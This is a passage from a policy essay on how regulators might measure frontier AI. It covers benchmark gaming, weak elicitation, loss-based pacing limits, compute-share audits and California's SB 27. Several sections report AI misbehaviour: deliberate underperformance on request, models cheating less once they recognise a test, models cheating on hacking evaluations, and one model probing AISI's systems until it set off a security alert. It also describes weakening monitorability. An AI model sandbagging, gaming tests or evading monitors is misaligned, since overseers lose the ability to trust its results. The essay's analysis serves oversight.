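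The lack of error estimates would matter a lot in court. Suppose a legal duty begins when a model can complete 50 per cent of some class of tasks, and a model completes 54 of the 100 in the test. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the model's true success rate may be below the threshold. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 tasks, and difficult hacking tasks are slow and expensive to write.

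### Raising a score

A benchmark with good construct validity can lose it once developers compete on it. The simplest cause is test questions getting into the training data. Bean and colleagues think this is likely even when developers act in good faith, because published questions spread across the internet. Their example is GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from memory.

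Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of their contests. Several of the researchers, including Sara Hooker, the critic of compute thresholds, worked for Cohere, which also competes on the site.

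They found that the site let some companies test several models privately without publishing all the scores. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its 2025 release of Llama 4. To see what a company could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four models from other developers ranked between them, so Cohere could have placed above or below all four depending on which score it published. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

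How much a company gains from many attempts is in dispute. The paper is inconsistent, giving a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned critique that seems to address an earlier version of the simulation, found a negligible effect from submitting 50 identical copies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the bias disappears quickly as users cast new votes. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

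LMArena is right about the part of the gain that comes from luck. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what the Cohere experiment had, the best of 27 identical copies will look about 20 points better than it is. Four times as many votes would halve that error, and a fresh set of votes would remove it. But new votes don't remove real differences between versions, so a company that tests 27 different models and picks the one voters like best will keep that advantage.

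That is harmless if the goal is to please voters, but a voter may prefer a friendly or confident answer to a correct one. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which the site said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The site then added the publicly available version as a separate entry. It also defended its policy, saying that it published only the score of the model that a company released. Willison objected that the company could still use the scores to choose which model to release.

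Training on the site's data has a larger effect. Singh, Nan and colleagues trained several copies of a model on the same amount of material but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a test made from similar questions, but did little to improve performance on other tasks.

A regulator can address selective reporting by requiring developers to register each official test before they run it and to submit every result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends much the same for Chatbot Arena, along with a limit on private versions. These measures would not stop a developer from practising on similar tasks beforehand.

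### Lowering a score

Developers want high scores on leaderboards but low scores on tests of hacking or biology where a high score triggers legal duties, so most experience with leaderboards is of limited help to a regulator.

A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything by making a weak effort to draw out what the model can do. This process, which AI researchers call elicitation, includes giving the model suitable tools, clear instructions, enough time and several attempts. Bean and colleagues mention an experiment in which models' best results came from answers they rarely gave, so the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any one try.

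Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 3 per cent of attempts. A developer that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 3 per cent, but with 50 independent attempts the model would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked and can tolerate 49 failures. Both figures are accurate, so a law that refers only to "the score" lets the developer choose which to report.

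It would be difficult to punish a developer for putting too little effort into these tests, because nobody knows what a better effort would have found until someone makes it. The law could instead specify a minimum number of attempts, a budget for each task and the tools the model must have. It could also require developers to work as hard on these tests as on the ones they advertise. That standard would be easier to enforce than "reasonable effort", because inspectors could use the company's own marketing as the comparison. If a model led the market in programming but did badly at finding security flaws, an inspector would have an obvious reason to repeat the test.

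A more dishonest developer could make the model itself do badly on the tests. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), an AISI report from December 2025 found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but AISI had not yet seen them do so without being told.

### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly show signs of recognising that they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document that describes the model's tests and safety, reports on an automated behaviour audit. A judge found that awareness of the test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these figures and criticises the card for not estimating how much the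 model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

Two experiments had conflicting results on this question. In one, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

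*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially. Stating the correct purpose shifted them in the opposite direction from stating an incorrect one. A regulator therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from the scores, because even the direction of the error varies.

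The trend extends to Chinese models, which went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*.

Evaluators can sometimes tell that a model has recognised a test by reading its written reasoning, but this method may become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's testing that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

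Most of this evidence is about how models behave rather than what they can do. A test of honesty or obedience can be worthless if a model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Recognising a test of ability distorts the result only if the model then does less than it can. A law that depends on a model's ability is therefore less exposed to this problem, though that may not last.

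### What a low score proves

A high score is clearer legal evidence than a low score. If a model finds a flag, a reviewer can read the record and confirm that it did so by hacking the system. If it finds nothing, the model may lack the ability, the developer may have put little effort into the test, or the model may have held back.

High scores need checking because cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, which could bring a harmless model under the law. Every model in AISI's analysis sometimes tried to cheat on the hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions. One test was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake, and the model tried so persistently to reach AISI's testing systems from outside that it set off a security alert. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand to prevent cheating from inflating scores, and they believe no successful cheating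 has affected their published results.

Reviewers cannot confirm a low score in the same way. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and reviewers remove every false success. If the test detects 90 per cent of the dangerous models, a low score reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. If it detects half of them, the chance is still 11 per cent, and if it detects a tenth, 18 per cent. The regulator usually doesn't know which detection rate applies. The rate falls when testers elicit the ability poorly or when models recognise that they are being tested, and neither problem can be identified from the score.

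A legislature can reasonably let a high score trigger duties, but it should be much more reluctant to let a low score end them. For example, a provider might offer low scores as evidence under the EU AI Act that its model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission could reject that evidence unless the provider also showed how hard it had tried to elicit the tested ability and how it had checked whether the model recognised the tests.

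### Which remedies help?

Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks unpublished, which protects a test against memorisation. The questions eventually leak, as they do with other secret tests. In AI tests, the developer also receives every question if the model runs on its computers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that companies connecting their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect all the questions those models receive. A regulator that wants to reuse its secret tasks should therefore run them on computers that the developer can't monitor. Developers may resist letting a copy of a very valuable model leave their premises.

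Outside evaluators are most useful against weak elicitation, because they gain nothing from a low score unless the developer chooses and pays them. They need more access than an ordinary customer has, which could include the model's full reasoning, a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and permission to train it further. Even AISI doesn't always get this much. It lacked full access to the reasoning of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave them out of part of its analysis of cheating. Asking the models about cheating was a poor substitute for reading their reasoning, since models that had tried to cheat described it as wrong less than half the time.

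Time is another constraint. AISI says that checking for cheating delays its results and can invalidate them. It also says that cheating significantly affected the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. If a law gave evaluators two weeks before each release, they might have to choose between finishing the tests and checking them for cheating.

Records of real use avoid some of the artificiality of tests. Hsu and Arnesen found their gap by comparing such records with test results, and OpenAI has begun to track it. This comparison is one of the few direct checks on predictive validity for these systems. But the records only become available after release, which is too late to prevent a first disaster, and the company holds most of them. They are also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since few users may have tried anything dangerous with it.

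A safety margin, meaning a trigger set below the level considered dangerous, needs no special access. Suppose experts judge that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. If the margin of error is 10 points and better tools might add another 15 after release, legal duties could begin at 35 per cent. As with a low compute threshold, the first duty should be light, such as an outside evaluation. The margin must also be based on evidence about how much elicitation usually adds. A 25-point margin fails if a developer can lower its model's score by 40 points.

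Of these four remedies, I expect outside evaluation to matter most for a law that depends on capability tests, because the other three work much better with it. Outside evaluators can keep tasks secret, compare test results with records of use, and measure how far a determined effort can raise a model's score above the one its developer got.

### The case against relying on measurement

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that better tests will not be enough, because tests of AI are part of the same competitive system that produces the models, so any successful test will become a target and lose its value. Teachers have to work out how to teach to the test, but they say AI training can do this without anyone planning it, which makes tests lose their value faster and makes the loss harder to stop. Replacing each failed benchmark with a harder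 one leaves regulators permanently behind.

They accept that measurement is useful but call it "inherently unstable". They want regulators to use several measures that limit one another, and independent bodies to focus mainly on examining the tests instead of the models. They also want oversight to cover who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure, not only whether a model has reached a set number.

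The argument is strongest for public benchmarks that developers use to guide training, and weaker for tests that an outside evaluator keeps private. Taking a test does not normally change a model's parameters, so the result affects later models only if the developer trains on the questions or similar ones, or uses the scores to choose between versions. An evaluator that withholds the tasks and detailed results makes both much harder, although a model may still recognise the test from what it learned elsewhere.

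The best reply is that their own proposals depend on measurement. To discover that a benchmark has stopped tracking real harm, people need some measure of real harm to compare it with. Their closing example, the Hubble Space Telescope, supports this reply. NASA launched the telescope in 1990 with a misshapen mirror because the instruments used to check the mirror were faulty and there was no effective independent check. A second, independent measurement would have caught the mistake before launch.

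Their proposals also have the fair notice problem that invalidated Montana's speed law. A panel that asks who is being harmed may notice dangers that no test covers, but developers still need a published trigger, even if the panel later replaces it.

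## What should be measured if the pace of AI progress is to be limited?

Compute thresholds and capability tests help a regulator decide which models need attention. In the autumn of 2026, several leading AI companies began to discuss rules that would instead slow the improvement of models. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that companies must avoid this happening "without human oversight". Such rules would therefore target progress that outpaces people's ability to understand and monitor AI. Nobody can measure that directly, so these rules also need a proxy.

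### Pretraining loss and OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models using pretraining loss as a proxy. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text or code before any post-training.

To calculate the loss, testers take text the model has not seen and look up the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that came next. The loss for that token is −ln *p*. If the model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the losses are about 0.11, 0.69, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average is 0.95. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, here about 2.6, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.6 equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the average loss.

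Pachocki believes that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, which he thinks of as building a compressor, because a program that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, lists the advantages Pachocki sees in using compression as a measure. One number covers a wide range of abilities, it doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and it may give warning of untested abilities. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

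The table combines OpenAI's figures from that report with some from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column assumes natural logarithms averaged over tokens.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
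| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, so even these small differences may matter. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, without knowing what they will be, and proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a replacement for the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning, so the limit would have no fixed end date.

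Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
- A loss figure doesn't tell anyone what a model can do, so it is detached from the tests on which people would act.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go, because some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader.

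Loss per token is hard to compare across companies partly because each company cuts text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a word, and the total loss for the word is 1.2. The loss per token is 1.2 if a company treats the word as one token, but 0.6 if it splits the word in two. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to it. Measuring loss per character of a shared text would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could build a suitable dataset fairly easily.

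Training data is a harder problem. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and better methods by a factor of 3.7. It compared the models on ten simple benchmarks rather than by their loss on one fixed text, because a model does well on text that resembles its training data. A common limit measured by loss on a shared dataset would have the same problem, because a company that trained on less code would have a higher loss on code, whether or not its model was weaker overall.

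### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's figures attracted attention mostly because of their timing. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), three researchers at the independent testing organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes the unreleased model.

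OpenAI would need about 17 months to get from 0.732 to 0.70 at the old rate, but only ten or eleven weeks at the new one. At that pace, a company might cross the first limit while negotiators were still arguing about it.

The sevenfold figure is uncertain. It is based on a small set of code from OpenAI's own codebase, and only a few of the 13 models came after the break. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times, and reports METR's caution that scores on Epoch AI's capability index did not speed up to match. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new way of splitting text into tokens it adopted with GPT-4o. If the new method produces fewer tokens, each token accounts for more of the loss, which would hide some real progress before 2026 and exaggerate the break. The philosopher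 Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement.

The break may also reflect OpenAI's own history more than the state of the field. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up when it released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of research.

Anthropic's curve gives that explanation some support. Loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It fell by another 0.054 in the 21 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the strongest unreleased Claude model, from November 2026, so the monthly rate was only about three quarters faster. The result depends on which models mark the ends of each period, and Anthropic measures loss on its own code. Still, Anthropic's progress in pretraining seems to have sped up far less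 than sevenfold.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also considers loss a much better guide to ability than training compute.

The simplest objection to measuring loss is that it misses everything a model learns in post-training. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index.

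| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) singles out GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is a more awkward case for Pachocki, because a limit of 0.89 would have stopped it and allowed o3, the more capable model. The last two rows show a smaller reversal between Anthropic models. The OpenAI and Claude losses are on different scales, and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) notes that outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves.

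The capability scores also have limits. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, explains that Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration, but tested OpenAI's models as they are available to the public. This difference could distort comparisons between companies, but it wouldn't explain a 22-point gap between two OpenAI models.

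Epoch AI's public index shows the same thing over a longer period. When the index sped up in April 2024, OpenAI's loss was almost flat, so a limit on loss would have restrained little in those years. The reverse happened in 2026, when loss fell much faster and the index did not keep up.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can easily make loss look worse. It can change how the learning rate decays towards the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or use a method that doesn't predict one token at a time. It can also let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. These changes need not weaken the finished model, and customers won't notice them because they don't pay for low loss. Making a model look weaker on a general capability index is much harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about the results. In terms of resistance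 to manipulation, this is the strongest argument for measuring the finished model, though a developer could still easily make its model look weaker if officials tested a special version that customers never used.

The remaining objection is that developers who obeyed the limit honestly would put more work into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan thinks the danger is greater. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model is scored. If one rewards the wrong thing, heavy training amplifies the mistake. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

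As further evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through the same round of post-training. In an automated audit, the models with larger and stronger pretraining behaved better. Misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If pretraining made no difference, four models would still fall in this order by chance one time in 24. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested. In peralice's experiment, that model cheated much less when told it was taking part in a benchmark, so it may have scored well in the audit partly because it recognized the test.

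OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. It found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan acknowledges this, and also that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request, but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch. The two companies disagree about which stage of training produces models that people can't oversee, and nobody has published strong enough evidence to settle it. A limit on pretraining makes more sense if OpenAI is right.

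Don't Worry About the Vase had complained a few days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative. Kaplan now proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three measures: general capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to allow this. After training a new model, a company would wait some days before using it for research on stronger AI.

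This set of measures is harder to game than loss alone, but to turn it into a limit, companies would have to agree on a threshold for each measure and on what happens when only one is exceeded. If they averaged the four, a developer could offset a dangerous rise in the ability to evade monitoring with a good result on another measure. A separate limit on each would prevent that. Developers would also get the capability scores later than the loss, after they had created the model.

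### A model that never writes the letter Z

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, examined a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, in which companies train no model with lower loss for at least the next few months. Larsen and colleagues illustrate how easily a developer could game this rule with a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z. Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the average loss infinite, so the model complies with any limit on how low loss may go. A model could still design a virus or run a research laboratory without using the letter.

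An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a milder version would look more natural. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the developer trains the model to give those tokens a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ instead of zero. Each of those tokens has a loss of about 100, which adds 0.1 to the average. The developer would report a loss of 0.80 for a model whose true loss is 0.70, hiding more than seven months of progress at the rate METR measured.

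Auditors could catch this by examining the loss token by token. Larsen and colleagues suggest that they also read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to recover any ability the developer had hidden. They admit that some cases would be hard to judge. If a company started predicting several tokens at once for good technical reasons, its figures would no longer mean the same thing, and nobody could easily tell whether the change was gaming or drift.

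Their other main worry is that a limit on loss would let companies keep discovering better algorithms without using them, building up what they call an overhang. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for earlier years, two years of unused discoveries would be worth an eightfold increase in compute. A company could apply them all at once when the limit was lifted or when it decided to break its promise, and somebody could also steal them.

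Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would help. An overhang does harm overall only if the later rush does more harm than the extra time does good, and almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. They expect people to notice blatant gaming and amend the standard. They also think post-training alone may be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, but they see this as a reason to add other limits rather than reject this one. They would support the proposal more strongly if a third party judged compliance and if it also restricted research into better pretraining algorithms. Larsen co-authored a rival scheme, so is not defending their own idea in partly endorsing this one.

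### How much would a limit on loss slow progress?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. The study used 19 reasoning models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on recent text, adjusted for differences in how the models cut text into tokens, and fitted an equation of the form

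capability score = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × release date in years.

Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (the coefficient *c*). The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so the first figure is 52 per cent of the second, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75. If this result also held for the leading companies, freezing loss would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. After two years, the best models would score about 14 points higher instead of 27.

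The estimate held up when Ivanov measured loss on web pages or miscellaneous text instead of code. This partly answers another of Ord's criticisms, that recent models may look better on OpenAI's chart because developers train them on more code. Looking at only one company's models changed the estimate more, but it stayed within the margin of error.

Ivanov acknowledges that it is much less certain whether the estimate applies to a real limit. The developers of the 19 models were free to improve pretraining. If a limit prevented that, they would move staff and chips into post-training, and *c* would probably rise. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3, made in about a year with almost no change in loss, suggests how fast a leading company can progress through post-training. But the easiest gains from reinforcement learning may already have been made, and later ones may need better base models.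 The 52 per cent figure is best read as describing what happened without a limit.

### The share of computing spent on research

A regulator could measure the work that improves AI models instead of the models themselves. Companies use their chips to serve customers as well as to train models and run experiments. A rule could limit the share that goes to research on more capable AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would report that share and how an auditor would check it.

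The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip, the person or account responsible, and the code or data involved. The entry for each research job must also list any other jobs and AI agents it started. The company then converts the hours on different chips into one unit, and AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count as capabilities work anything that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms, producing training data, training itself, and the internal use of models to help with any of these.

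In their example, a company with no limit spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research and 19 per cent on serving customers. Another 2 per cent serves customers but counts as capabilities work, because the company later trains on the conversations. This brings the capabilities total to 66 per cent. A limit might reduce that total to 20 per cent and raise the share for customers to 51 per cent.

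The company would publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 projects it had not classed as capabilities work. It would choose these projects at random, with probability proportional to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute were really capabilities research, 30 draws would have a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one such project. If only a fiftieth were, the chance would be 45 per cent, but six months of reports would almost certainly include one. This only helps if the description is honest enough for a reader to recognise the project as mislabelled, which is why Dean and Larsen also want a third-party auditor.

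They examine seven kinds of attack on the system. Two of the most worrying to them can happen without any intent to deceive. A company can use computing power outside its own records, for example at another firm, or it can classify capabilities research as something else. The second is especially hard to police because a researcher who makes a model follow instructions more reliably may honestly consider this safety work, although it also makes the model more useful. They recommend that each report state explicitly that the company is doing neither. If the statement were false, the company would be lying to the public, and eventually to investors or regulators.

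Dean and Larsen do not think basic logging and auditing would work if companies tried hard to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even then. They base this figure on reasoning about a design, not on a trial. If the 6 per cent means percentage points of total compute, a company limited to 20 per cent could be using 26 per cent, almost a third more than the rule allows.

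Limiting the share of compute used for capabilities research also doesn't limit the total amount. Cutting the share from 66 to 20 per cent initially reduces that research compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute doubles every year, its research compute will return to the original amount in about 21 months without breaking the limit. The regulator would have to lower the percentage regularly or limit the absolute amount. Better algorithms would also weaken the limit, since researchers would learn more from each hour on a chip.

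### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would write this measure into law. Senator Josh Becker introduced it in December 2026, and its limits would take effect on 1 April 2027. Lifland and colleagues, who favour the bill, describe two main mechanisms.

The compute cap limits the share of computing that can go to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It applies to developers above the bill's thresholds for research spending and training compute. The deployment lag applies to each model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For a set period after last changing the model's parameters, the developer may train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work, but may not use it to automate AI research. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the lag blank.

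Anthropic's strongest unreleased model had a capability score of 175.8 in August and 186.3 in November. With a three-month lag, Anthropic's researchers would have spent November working with something like the August model, about 10 points weaker. A lag has more effect as AI does more of the research, whereas a cap slows the work immediately, even if people do all of it.

Lifland and colleagues see the exemption for models below 10²⁵ FLOP as the main weakness, and they recommend removing or revising it. A company could train a new model just under the threshold and immediately use it for research. They think such a model can probably already beat the older, larger ones that a lag of several months would allow. That would require faster progress than in the past. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is about as good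 as one trained with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP six months earlier, and many leading models use far more than that. The worry is still reasonable, because developers can also distil a large model into a small one, and efficiency seems to have improved quickly in 2026.

The same 10²⁵ FLOP threshold affects who counts as a very large developer. The bill's $1 billion threshold for research spending includes computing and staff, but only for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could spend $3 billion in total and avoid the cap by doing most of its research on smaller models. It could also leave research to start-ups, which could use its newest models without a lag and later sell it the results.

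Another problem is that the bill counts computing in operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company has 100 old chips and 100 new ones, and each new chip does 1.5 times as much useful work as an old one but has twice the official speed. If the company does all its research on the old chips, research takes 40 per cent of the useful work but only 33 per cent of the computing measured by official speed. A company with only one type of chip could not lower its reported share this way, so the rule would also treat competitors unequally. A fixed conversion table from the regulator would remove most of the advantage.

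Developers would have to publish reports on how they use their compute, what their models can do, and how much their employees say AI speeds up their work, but independent verification would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. The regulator could not audit them before then. Only the Attorney General could enforce the law, with daily fines for each violation of up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The English hospital targets show the risk of attaching penalties to figures that organisations supply themselves. From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could also limit progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of computing for safety, which might let it close some gaps before the legislature acts.

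### What each limit would encourage

Companies would respond differently to each of these limits, and some responses would be welcome. A company that has to cut its research share can do so honestly by serving more customers, perhaps at lower prices, but nobody benefits when a company makes its loss look worse.

| What the rule limits | What it misses | What companies would do more of |
|---|---|---|
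| Pretraining loss | Gains from post-training and from computation when a model runs | Reinforcement learning, technical choices that raise the reported loss, storing up unused algorithms |
| Capability after training | Abilities that no benchmark covers | Weak elicitation, special versions for testing |
| Research share of compute | Better algorithms, growth in total compute | Serving customers, relabelling research, using outside firms |
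| Use of new models in research (deployment lag) | Research by people and by exempt models | Research with small models, building up stronger models for later |

Loss and the research share each cover some of the other's gaps. If a limit on loss pushes a company into reinforcement learning, Dean and Larsen's system would count the chips used for that training as capabilities research. If the company instead finds better pretraining algorithms that need no extra chips, its loss should fall. To evade both limits, a company would have to falsify two kinds of records held by different teams.

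Better reinforcement learning methods could still go undetected, because they can raise a model's abilities without lowering its loss or using more compute. Detecting those gains requires capability tests, which may fail to elicit a model's full abilities or may mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Of the four, the research share seems the best candidate for the binding limit, because it restricts the activity that drives progress and leaves records that an auditor can check against the number of chips a company owns. However, it would need working audits from the first day, which SB 27 does not yet provide.

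## How can regulators notice that a proxy has failed, and how should they revise it?

Any of these limits could stop working after becoming law, even while the figures companies report look as good as ever. A regulator therefore needs evidence from outside the compliance reports to know whether a proxy still tracks its target concept.

### Bunching

Official statistics may already contain some of that evidence. When a duty begins at a threshold, cases that would have fallen slightly above it tend to collect just below it, which economists call bunching. The spike in English ambulance response times at just under eight minutes was an example.

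In France, many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) studies the effect of this threshold in data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. Without a threshold, the number of firms would fall smoothly as size increases. The paper adds the cost of the laws to a standard economic model in which better managers run larger firms. The model then predicts too many firms just under 50 employees and too few just over. It also predicts that firms well above 50 will be slightly smaller than they would be without the laws, because each worker costs more. By fitting this pattern to the data, the paper estimates that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

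An analyst can test for bunching without a full economic model. She fits a smooth curve to the number of firms at each size well below the threshold, extends the curve past the threshold, and compares the predicted counts with the recorded ones. If the curve predicts 200 firms with 49 employees, chance would usually shift the count by about 14 either way, so a count of 400 would be overwhelming evidence of bunching.

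A regulator can also use the gap above the threshold to estimate what manipulation costs. In the earlier chemical example, escaping the duties saved a firm £10,000, and firms with between 100 and 120 units hid enough stock to escape. If the regulator saw the gap end at 120, it could divide £10,000 by 20 and conclude that hiding a unit costs about £500. This estimate works only if the cost is much the same for every firm.

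Bunching proves that a threshold has changed behaviour, but not that anyone is gaming it. A French owner with 49 employees may have decided not to hire another, split the business in two, or misreported the headcount. Comparing the reported headcount with social security payments would help to show which happened. Bunching can be harmful even without gaming. According to the 2013 working paper by Garicano and colleagues, workers lost most from the French threshold and small firms gained most. The total loss was under 1 per cent of national income if wages could adjust, but over 5 per cent if they couldn't fall.

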